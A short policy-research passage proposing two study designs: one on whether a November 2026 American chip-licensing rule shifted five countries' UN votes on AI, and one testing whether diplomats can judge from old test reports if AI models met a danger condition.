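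The American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 made five countries, including Brazil and Singapore, more dependent on Washington, which allows an early test of their independence. Researchers could compare their later UN votes on AI with those of similar countries outside the rule, using the February vote on the UN's scientific panel as the baseline. Five countries are too few for a firm answer, but if all five moved towards the American position while similar countries didn't, that would be stronger evidence of changed votes than any of the aid studies provides. If they voted as before, a harder test would be a vote that threatened an American company's income.

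Governments could test whether diplomats know enough to vote by using old models whose behaviour is now well understood. They could give diplomats the test reports from before each model's release and ask whether the model met a stated danger condition. Some diplomats would come from states with testing institutes and some from states without, and half of those without would have shared advisers. If the diplomats with shared advisers did about as well as those from states with institutes, a lack of national expertise would be a poor reason to deny a state a vote. If even American and Chinese officials often got the answer wrong, the council would need better tests more than better-informed members.
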